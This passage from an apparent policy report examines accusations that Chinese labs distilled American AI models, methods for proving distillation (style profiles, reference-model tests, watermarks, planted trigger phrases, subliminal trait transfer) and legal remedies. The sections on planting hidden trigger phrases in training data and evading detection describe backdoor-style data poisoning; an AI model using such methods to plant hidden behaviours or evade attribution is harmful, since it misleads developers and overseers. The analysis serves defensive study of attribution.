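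Some details in the advisory are puzzling. Its list of the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The list makes sense only if it covers later updates of R1 and V3 and "mid-2025" is used very loosely. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published its weights under a license that lets anyone build on them.

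The advisory also says Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report says the campaigns it had attributed since February targeted its Opus-class models, and it mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Z.AI's abandoned attempt to collect hacking skills. The agencies may have had evidence from a cloud platform or a reseller that Anthropic lacked, but as they stand the two accounts are hard to reconcile. None of this gives much reason to doubt that the campaigns took place, but it does make the advisory a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

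### What Chinese documents show

Reuters has twice searched Chinese documents for evidence that doesn't depend on American companies' records. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (ChinaTechNews, July 2026) summarized the first review, which covered more than 80 academic papers and patents. Researchers at military and security-linked institutions described using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train small, specialized models that can run locally. Some of the material came from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group.

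The November review, which AsiaOne carried, covered more than 300 documents and mostly civilian work. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had GPT-4o mini translate them, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper identifies the teacher, the student and the number of examples, and none of the American accusations gives that much detail for a single model. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

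In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described having GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to companies short of chips because one expensive query can be reused many times.

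These small, openly described projects show that training on American models' answers is normal practice in Chinese research, including inside one of the accused companies. They don't prove that the secret campaigns in Anthropic's reports took place. Government documents in the review encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

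Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, though it can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems. This is Reuters' own summary rather than an experimental result, but Kratsios had conceded the point about full capabilities in April. The claim also fits the experiments in which a student model's size and pretraining limited what it could learn from its teacher.

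### Replies from Beijing and the companies

Beijing publicly rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, the Associated Press reported. An embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Commerce Ministry said the charge had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Caixin's headline focused on Anthropic's claim that Chinese models had leaked Chinese users' data to Claude, which may worry Chinese readers more.

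Chinese officials were less absolute in private. When U.S. Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments, a U.S. official told Reuters.

State media made the economic argument. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the June letter an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leading companies. Anthropic accused SenseTime of distillation less than three months later.

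The companies themselves have mostly not commented. None of the six in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June or to the state-run Global Times, which published Chen and Zhang's article. Alibaba did deny a separate allegation about the supply of AI chips, SCSP notes. A company might have legal reasons for staying silent, so silence isn't an admission. Beijing's general denials are therefore the main reply to quite specific claims about accounts, dates and request patterns.

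### From volume to gain

The counts come from companies with an interest in the matter. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and its February post presents distillation as a reason for them. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment in which the company is both victim and hero. The providers also decide which requests count as distillation, and outsiders cannot check those decisions. But the disclosures are also awkward for the companies. OpenAI told Congress that distillation had continued and grown more sophisticated despite its attempts to stop it, and Anthropic revealed that distillers had obtained some of the reasoning it tries to hide. The companies' interest is a good reason to treat the exact totals with care, but it is weak evidence that the campaigns never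 happened.

A large number of exchanges also doesn't show a large gain in capability. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had. Alibaba used Claude to collect reasoning traces, but also for ordinary engineering, such as building internal software and reinforcement learning environments.

People who study the competition disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Mahmood argues that independent research would be very unlikely to keep the best Chinese models a steady few months behind the best American ones. But companies that follow the leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff or copying their product ideas would also trail by a fairly regular interval. Mahmood acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, sees strong evidence that Chinese companies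 distil American models, but considers it unlikely that this is the main reason they keep up. A U.S. official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told the agency it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Defenders of the Chinese companies also point out that American developers distil, and the advisory calls the technique legitimate. But American companies usually distil their own models to make smaller ones, so the comparison doesn't excuse fake accounts or broken terms of service. American distillation is still evidence against the idea that the technique achieves little, because companies wouldn't sell distilled models that had learned nothing useful. However, these companies have fuller access to their teacher models than an API customer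 gets.

Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The agencies connect Kimi K2 with GPT-4o, MiniMax's M2 with Claude and Gemini, and StepFun's Step 4 with Claude and GPT-5. None of these accusations includes a measurement of how much worse the model would have been without the distilled data. Anthropic says distillation brought significant gains in its own research, but those gains were in its own student models, not in Qwen or Kimi.

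Comparing the same model trained with and without the American models' answers would measure the gain directly, but only the accused companies have the data and base models to do that. Anthropic came closest to a natural experiment with MiniMax, whose campaign it detected before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic knew that MiniMax was mainly targeting agentic coding and tool use. An outsider with that information could have checked whether the finished model improved more in those skills than in others. Even a clear jump would leave some doubt, because a company that collects coding answers probably also has its own researchers working on coding.

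## Proving that one model was trained on another's outputs

A provider that wants to punish a distiller first has to show that the distiller trained on the provider's outputs. The fourth premise assumes that it can. Researchers call this attribution, and the evidence can come from the provider's records or from the student model's behavior.

### What a provider's records show

Anthropic based its February accusations on records such as network addresses, request metadata and shared payment methods. Such records can identify who collected the answers, often with little room for an innocent explanation.

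The provider's records can't show what the laboratory did with the answers. It may have trained on them, used them to compare its own model with Claude, or thrown them away. If it did train on them, the records don't show which model it trained. The requests offer some hints, since few people need tens of thousands of graded solutions for anything but training. But if a laboratory buys other people's conversations, the records identify only the people who had those conversations. Outsiders can't check the records, because publishing them would expose customers and show distillers what to hide.

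Tests on the student model can fill some of these gaps, and anyone can repeat them if the student is public.

### Models that give a rival's name

Chatbots sometimes identify themselves as a competitor's product. A student model trained on ChatGPT's answers may name OpenAI when a user asks who made it, because many of those answers mention OpenAI. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) measures distillation using both these identity contradictions and the similarity of models' answers. It finds a high degree of distillation in most well-known models, both open and closed, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

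It also finds more distillation in base models than in their fine-tuned versions. Web text would produce this pattern, because a base model trained on many pages of ChatGPT's answers may identify itself as ChatGPT until its developer trains it to give its own name. Developers mostly use a teacher model's answers in fine-tuning, so deliberate distillation should leave more traces after that stage than before it.

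A distiller can also easily keep its model from giving the wrong name by deleting every example that contains "OpenAI" from its data. The test therefore misses distillers who do this and flags careless developers, including innocent ones.

### Grammar and probabilities

A teacher model's sentence structure is harder to remove from the training data than its name. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, replace each word of an answer with its part of speech and count the sequences of three to five tags. They average these counts over many prompts to build a profile of each candidate teacher, and measure the distance $\delta_i(S, T)$ between the student's answer to prompt $i$ and the profile of teacher $T$.

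Some teachers write in a way that resembles everyone else, so a short distance may mean little. To correct for this, the researchers subtract $\mu_i(T)$, the average distance of the other candidate teachers from $T$ on the same prompt, and divide by $\sigma(T)$, the spread of those distances:

$$Z(S, T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S, T) - \mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)}$$

The candidate with the lowest $Z$ is the likely teacher. If the runner-up is too close, the method gives no verdict.

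Jang and colleagues tested the method on 12 public models that various groups had built by training DeepSeek's small R1 students further, mostly through reinforcement learning (RL) without new R1 text. The method picked R1 out of ten candidates for all 12 models, and did not pick it for the two Qwen models that DeepSeek had used to make those students. So a teacher's style can survive RL, even though RL undid much of the harm from altered answers in other experiments. In a separate test on 19 students, the method did not wrongly identify another model as the teacher when the researchers removed the true one from the list.

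The method was much worse at identifying the teacher when the list of candidates included closely related models, and further fine-tuning the student on other data could make the original teacher impossible to identify. Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect distillation doesn't establish that none took place.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier model from the same family, called the reference. For each candidate teacher, they measure how much better the student predicts that teacher's text than the reference does:

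$$f = \ell_{\text{reference}} - \ell_{\text{student}}$$

where $\ell$ is a model's average penalty per token. Suppose the penalty on Claude's text falls from 1.1 in the reference to 0.8 in the student, and the penalty on Llama's text falls from 0.65 to 0.6. The student still finds Llama easier to predict, but it has moved much further toward Claude, which makes Claude the likelier teacher.

This method correctly identified the teacher for all 19 of the team's own student models and for seven public models trained on R1's output. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough. But when the researchers hid R1's reasoning traces and used only its final answers, accuracy on the public models fell to zero, so hiding traces probably also makes distillation harder to prove. If a distiller uses a helper model to rebuild the traces, the test might identify the helper instead. Rawat and colleagues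 leave that question open.

Picking the most likely teacher from a list of candidates is also easier than deciding whether any of them was the teacher. With a cutoff chosen on the team's own student models, the method was right in 85.5 percent of those cases but in only 53.6 percent of cases involving the public models. The method needs a reference model from before the distillation. When Jang and colleagues used an already distilled model as the reference, it identified R1 for only 3 of the 12 descendants.

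Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, estimate the error rate directly by training two sets of stand-in models, one with the teacher's traces and one without, and checking which set the suspect resembles more. In a small study, the test identified every distilled model at a 2 percent significance level. The suspects had 3 billion weights, and few auditors could afford to train stand-ins for a suspect with 750 billion.

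### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can prepare evidence in advance by watermarking its model's answers. In one common scheme, the software uses a secret key and the previous two tokens to pick a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" at each step. It then adds 3 to the raw score of every green token, which multiplies the token's odds against any non-green token by about 20. About 25 percent of the tokens in ordinary text are green, so anyone with the key can recognize watermarked text by its higher share of green tokens.

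Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether a student picks up the excess. They had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tuned a Llama 1 model on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples. If the student has never seen marked text, the number of green tokens among $N$ that it predicts has

$$\text{mean} = 0.25N, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times N}$$

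For the 225,000 tokens in one test, the number of green tokens expected by chance is 56,250, with a standard deviation of about 205. A green share of 25.4 percent would therefore occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Even an excess too small for a reader to notice can be strong evidence.

Each p-value below is the chance of seeing such an excess in a student that never trained on marked text. The p-values depend on how much the provider can see.

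| The provider's access to the student | Provider knows which answers the distiller collected | Provider doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Has the weights | below 10⁻³⁰ with 1 percent marked data | below 10⁻⁵ with 5 percent |
| Can only send requests | below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1 percent | below 10⁻⁵ with 10 percent |

The test must exclude certain repeated sequences from its count. When the researchers included them, it flagged a model that had not been trained on the other model's outputs, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

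A second round of fine-tuning on text written by people weakened the evidence, raising the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence. Sander and colleagues expect that rephrasing the marked answers would also weaken it, but they did not test rephrasing or reinforcement learning.

Ma and colleagues got much worse results from the same kind of watermark. After 20 questions, they did not detect it in either of two Llama students, and it cut the teacher's accuracy on school mathematics from 88.8 to 71.2 percent. Their detection results are compatible with those of Sander's team, because 20 answers contain only a few thousand tokens and Sander's team counted hundreds of thousands. The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem for a company whose customers pay for correct answers.

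No watermark helps with answers that a distiller collected before the provider began marking them.

### Planted phrases and hidden traits

Ma and colleagues also used their trace-rewriting method to add a watermark that can be detected with one question. The rewriting model inserts a short statement of the form "trigger = target" into a tenth of the teacher's reasoning traces. A student trained on these traces learns to answer the trigger with the target, which other models would not be expected to do.

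With five test questions, the researchers detected the mark in 100 percent of trials with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 98 percent with a small Qwen and 55 percent with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. With 20 questions, detection in the smaller Llama rose to 99 percent. The false alarm rate never exceeded 2 percent. The researchers then tried to remove the mark by deleting the text around every equals sign, by paraphrasing, and with a training method designed to scrub watermarks. The mark remained detectable each time, and the students got worse at mathematics.

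These distillers didn't know what the planted phrase was, but a real distiller could look for it. An irrelevant statement that recurs in a tenth of the traces should stand out to anyone who compares thousands of them. A provider that hides its traces would also have to put the phrase in the summary or the answer, where customers would see it. It could limit both problems by marking only the answers it sends to suspected distillers. It would do better still to give each suspected network of accounts a different phrase. If one of those phrases later appeared in a rival's model, it would link that model to particular accounts, which neither the model nor the provider's records could do alone.

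An ideal mark would be invisible even to someone who read every training example. Subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, looks at first like a way to make one. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a Qwen model to love wolves, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. After another copy of Qwen trained on 10,000 of these lists, it mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", up from 9 percent before.

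The effect is too fragile to serve as proof. It fell to 13 percent when the researchers left out the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training. It appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

The teacher and student in these experiments were also copies of the same model, and Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally didn't pass between models with different origins. A Chinese laboratory that trains its own base model on Claude's answers would therefore be very unlikely to inherit a hidden trait this way. The effect matters more to companies that distil their own models, since a flaw in the teacher could reach the student through data that looks clean.

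### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that, before any test, an investigator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain model was distilled from ChatGPT. A style test gives a positive result for 90 percent of distilled models and 20 percent of others. If the result is positive, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{distilled} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66$$

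A test that catches nine distillers in ten still leaves a one-in-three chance that the accusation is false.

Chatbot answers on the open web make false positives more likely, because a model that trains on web pages picks up some of ChatGPT's phrasing even if its developer has never sent OpenAI a request. If this raises the share of innocent models that test positive from 20 to 50 percent, the probability of guilt after a positive result falls to 0.44. A model legally distilled from an open model can also pick up the habits of any model whose outputs were used to train the open one.

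A second style test adds less evidence than an independent test would, because web text can mislead both style tests in the same way. If their errors were independent, a second positive would raise the probability of distillation from 66 to 90 percent, but the real gain is smaller. Account records are more useful because they rest on different facts. If those records had already made distillation 90 percent likely, a positive result on the original style test would raise the probability to 98 percent.

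Planted marks are also more reliable evidence, because an arbitrary phrase is unlikely to appear in the answers of a model that wasn't distilled from the provider's. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, finding the mark raises the 30 percent suspicion to 97 percent. This advantage would shrink if the provider marked everyone's answers and customers posted them online.

A negative result can be very weak evidence that a model was not distilled. With the original style test, a negative result would lower the investigator's suspicion from 30 to 5 percent. If hidden traces and later training cut the share of distillers the test catches from 90 to 30 percent, a negative result would lower suspicion only to 27 percent.

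### Did DeepSeek-R1 learn from OpenAI?

The longest-running attribution dispute concerns DeepSeek's R1. Soon after the model's release in January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence linking DeepSeek to distillation, but Data Center Dynamics noted that OpenAI offered no proof. The outlet also cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leave through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, and believed the accounts were affiliated with DeepSeek. Microsoft and OpenAI said they had blocked suspicious accounts at the time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" but did not describe it.

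This evidence all comes from the provider's side. It suggests that people connected with DeepSeek collected OpenAI's answers shortly before R1 appeared, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained R1 on them.

DeepSeek gave its own account in Nature that September. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a forerunner, R1-Zero, made by applying RL directly to DeepSeek's V3 base model. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in the required format and gave the model no example solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. R1 itself also learned from several thousand example traces, which DeepSeek says it made by having people and its own models rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a more readable form.

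DeepSeek added details about R1's training data in response to peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The team told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages and so had absorbed whatever AI-generated text they contained. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* calls the disclosure of training data opaque, and nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm the denial without the data.

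R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, only two points above R1-Zero, so if the account of R1-Zero is accurate, training on OpenAI's answers in the later stages can't have added much mathematical ability. Those stages improved ordinary conversation far more, raising the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chatbots' answers to everyday requests, from 24.7 to 87.6. If OpenAI's answers helped R1, the help would most likely show there. OpenAI was also hiding o1's reasoning traces by then, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have copied them from the API.

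Rawat and colleagues ran their test on R1, using a much smaller DeepSeek model as the reference. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. A second test looks for unusual Unicode characters that o1 and o3 often use. R1 scored 0.94 on this test, while four students that the team had trained on o1's answers scored between 0.06 and 0.07.

A score 13 times higher than any known o1 student's is suspicious, but it also suggests that the small reference model was a poor match for R1. The researchers call their findings preliminary. When they ran the same method on OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS, for which they had no good reference, it ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview highest, which is unlikely to mean that OpenAI distilled DeepSeek. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work.

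A September 2026 advisory from American security agencies lists 12 American models as teachers of R1 and V3. Most of the list can't apply to the original R1, which was released before models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear |
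| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | No |
| "GPT-4 Nano", presumably GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and the models from that spring could have contributed to the update. Those from the summer and autumn could have contributed only to later versions of V3. The two that certainly came before R1, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are not reasoning models, and o1 isn't on the list. The skills that the NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek extracted include legal work, question answering, creative writing and acting as an assistant, which is more consistent with improving conversation than mathematics. The agencies may have unpublished evidence. Their published evidence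 supports the claim that DeepSeek trained on American models' answers, but not the claim that R1 learned to reason from them.

OpenAI could probably test this itself. Models usually give a higher probability to text they have trained on, and Sander and colleagues found that this can reveal training on unmarked answers if the investigator has the student's weights and knows which answers the distiller collected. R1's weights are public, and OpenAI presumably kept records of the accounts it blocked. It could check whether R1 gives a higher probability to the answers sent to those accounts than to similar answers sent to other customers at the same time. Web text in R1's training data would affect both groups about equally, so it couldn't explain a difference. If OpenAI has run such a test, it hasn't published the result.

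## Terms of service, intellectual property and government action

A provider that can prove a rival trained on its answers can punish the rival only if the rival broke a law or contract and has to obey the court that enforces it. If either condition is not met, the fourth premise, that developers can prove violations and punish them, fails.

### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers forbids them to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) do not allow developers to "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services".

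Anthropic's ban is the widest because it isn't limited to models. Read literally, it prohibits a software company from using Claude to write a rival coding tool, even if the company never trains a model. OpenAI's ban applies to the answers, so it covers a customer who collected them for an innocent purpose and trained on them a year later. That customer would have a better defense under Anthropic's wording, which depends on why the customer used the service. OpenAI also allows exceptions. Its older *Business Terms* let customers train private classifiers on its answers and fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

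None of the three clauses defines what counts as competing. That leaves a lot of room for argument, because the companies sell general-purpose models that do part of nearly every office job.

Anthropic and OpenAI assign to the customer whatever rights they have in the outputs, and Google says it won't claim ownership of them. These terms reassure customers who build products on the outputs, but they also mean the companies are trying to restrict the use of text they do not claim to own.

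### Breach of contract

Variant's *License to Distill* says that Anthropic's terms probably bind whoever opens an account, because courts routinely enforce agreements that users accept by clicking a button. Variant is an investment firm that would benefit if distillation were legal, though it also sets out the opposing arguments.

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. A laboratory that buys answers from a reseller or data vendor has not agreed to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could sue the seller, but to hold the laboratory liable it would have to show that the two acted together. If the laboratory opened the accounts itself under false names, Anthropic would have to prove who was behind them, which it may be able to do from its records.

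Outside Europe, Anthropic's terms are governed by California law and send disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco, though either side can ask a court to order the other to stop. Variant calls a claim against a Chinese laboratory "a right without a remedy", because an American court could rule for Anthropic but could rarely make the laboratory pay. An arbitrator's award might be easier to enforce, since China has joined the treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards, but the laboratory could argue that it never agreed to arbitrate.

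The damages may also be too small to deter anyone. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. In the earlier example, a distiller bought $5 million of answers and saved $35 million on post-training. Under this limit, losing the case would cost it another $5 million and leave it $30 million ahead. The limit applies only as far as the law permits, and a court might refuse to apply it to a customer who used fake accounts. OpenAI could recover more because its agreement allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the ban, and removes the cap for willful misconduct.

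A distiller could also argue that the ban itself is unenforceable. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides (preempts) state contract claims that interfere with it. Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) predicts that any developer enforcing such terms will face this objection. The developer probably owns no copyright in the outputs, so it is using a contract to control how other people reproduce them.

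The most relevant ruling is *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). The social network X sued Bright Data for scraping its users' posts in breach of X's terms. The federal court accepted that the terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the claim, because X didn't own the posts and, by imposing the same standard terms on everyone, was claiming a copyright owner's power to exclude. The parties settled in 2025 before any appeal.

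Anthropic's position looks uncomfortably similar, as Variant points out, but Anthropic has some good counterarguments. The court said that negotiated contracts between sophisticated companies didn't raise the same concern. API customers pay for access, whereas the leading cases against such terms involved free public websites. A review of four decades of rulings found that courts let most contract claims survive at least one common form of the preemption argument.

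A distiller could also argue under antitrust law that a seller shouldn't be able to make every customer promise not to compete. In 2024, a federal court let *Crowder v. LinkedIn* go ahead, a lawsuit alleging that LinkedIn gave API access only to companies that made such a promise. To win, though, a distiller would have to show that the ban harms competition as a whole, which is difficult while customers can choose among several developers' models. So the developer's contract claim is fairly good against an American company that signed up under its own name, but poor against a foreign laboratory that bought its data from someone else.

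### Who owns an answer

Copyright binds everyone, including people who never accepted the terms of service, but it protects only work with a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office has repeatedly said that AI-generated material doesn't qualify on its own. An answer from Claude therefore probably has no copyright owner, even if the contract says the customer owns it. Copyright in the weights doesn't help the provider either, because a distiller never copies them and a training process, not a human author, sets their values.

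*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) also rules out copyright and considers patents a poor fit, since distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. It opposes a new right in outputs, which would let AI companies control what people later do with text the companies didn't write.

A developer with a valid copyright would still face a fair use defense, which permits some copying for new purposes. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a court rejected that defense from a startup that trained a legal research tool on copied case summaries. But people, not a model, wrote those summaries, and the court limited its ruling to AI that doesn't generate content. An appeals court heard the case in June 2026 and had not ruled when Variant published its analysis.

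### Trade secrets

American trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A closed model's weights easily qualify. But a distiller sees only the model's answers, which the provider sells to anyone with an account. The law also allows reverse engineering, which means buying a product honestly and studying how it works.

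The best precedent for providers is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held in 2020 that collecting them on a scale no person could match might be an improper way to acquire the secret database behind them. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes the case in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* and thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation, but Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim is very unlikely to succeed.

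They disagree because enough insurance quotes, put together, reproduce the secret database, whereas millions of Claude's answers don't reproduce its weights. The answers do help another model learn to do similar work. A provider would have to persuade a court to treat the answers as a proxy for the secret, and no court has accepted this, according to Variant. Toner suggested a narrower claim to the Senate, that distillation might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

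Hidden reasoning traces could strengthen the claim. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the legal position would be different if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. In September, Anthropic reported that distillers had obtained some of the reasoning it tries to hide. A provider that withholds its traces can argue that it kept them secret, so hiding them may help in court even if it does little to stop a student model from learning. The claim would be weaker against a distiller that used another model to rebuild the traces from summaries, since the provider sent those summaries itself.

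Companies that build on a distilled model are harder to hold liable than the developer that distilled it. A startup may build on an open-weight model without knowing that the model's developer distilled a closed one. The federal statute covers people who "had reason to know" that someone had misappropriated a secret, and Beck Reed Riden considers it unclear whether that includes such a startup. The many public accusations would make it harder for a company building on one of the named Chinese models to claim it didn't know.

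### Faked accounts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, covers access to a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted it as governing which parts of a system people may enter, whatever their reasons. A customer with a valid account who trains a model on the answers, or a user who sells their own conversations, has probably broken a contract without committing a computer crime.

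A ban changes this, because courts in web-scraping cases have accepted that a person lacks authorization if they return through fake accounts after a company has revoked their access. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. If Anthropic can show that the same people were behind both the accounts it banned in the Alibaba campaign and the ones that replaced them, unauthorized access looks like its strongest claim. Providers also have a legal reason to ban accounts promptly, because a ban removes any doubt about whether the distiller still had permission.

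A private plaintiff must also show at least $5,000 in losses. Some courts count only harm to the computer system, while others accept the cost of investigating the intrusion and strengthening defenses, which would surely exceed that amount for a campaign of this size. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the United States often can't enforce criminal charges against people in China, even if investigators can identify them.

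Nobody seems to have tested these theories against a large-scale distiller. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic had announced no lawsuit when it accused three laboratories in February. Variant was still discussing such a lawsuit as a hypothetical in August or later. In a related case, *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in 2025, a medical AI company alleges that a competitor used fake health-professional credentials to extract its model's hidden instructions.

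An American defendant would be much easier to sue. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other companies' AI to validate one's own. xAI has assets in the United States and no foreign government to shelter it. Beck Reed Riden and Sokhansanj both describe the testimony, but neither mentions a suit by OpenAI over it. OpenAI may have had other reasons not to sue, such as not wanting lawyers to examine its own training data.

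### The companies' own training data

Critics object that AI companies themselves trained on other people's work without permission, and Anthropic's settlement with authors is one example. In December 2025, writers including the journalist John Carreyrou sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies for training on pirated books, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025). In June 2026, Gizmodo discussed Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba alongside a lawsuit by publishers who say they have received "not a cent" for their work.

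The companies can reply that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, while a chatbot usually doesn't replace the books it was trained on. Fair use depends heavily on whether a copy substitutes for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court accepted that training on books was fair use, although Anthropic settled the claims over how it had obtained them.

That reply is weaker in Anthropic's dispute with Reddit. Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping its site in breach of its user agreement, and Anthropic argued that federal copyright law preempted the claims. A distiller would use the same argument against Anthropic's own terms. In March 2026, a federal court rejected it for the purpose of deciding where to hear the case, partly because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance. Anthropic has since raised preemption again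 in state court. If Reddit wins, Anthropic will gain a useful precedent against distillers.

The objection is strongest as an argument against giving AI companies new property rights in their outputs. Sokhansanj argues that letting frontier laboratories learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them would concentrate the industry further. The objection is a weak excuse for using fake accounts and stolen cards, and it is irrelevant to whether copied models are dangerous.

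### Washington's response

The White House's April 23 accusation came in a memorandum from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The memorandum committed the government to share intelligence on foreign distillation campaigns with American laboratories, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy think tank IAPS, says the memorandum needs specific accountability mechanisms and measures that address distillers' access to advanced chips. In July, the office accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. Moonshot disputes this, Variant reports.

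Members of Congress have proposed several laws. The table gives the last reported step for each, all in 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House) | Identify distillers and sellers of fraudulent accounts, with power to impose sanctions | Approved by committee, April |
| Hagerty–Kim amendment to the annual defense bill | Blacklist or sanction Chinese firms that improperly access American models' output | Planned, June |
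| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to access through cloud services | In committee, June |
| Antitrust bill | Protect companies that share information about distillation | Introduced, July |
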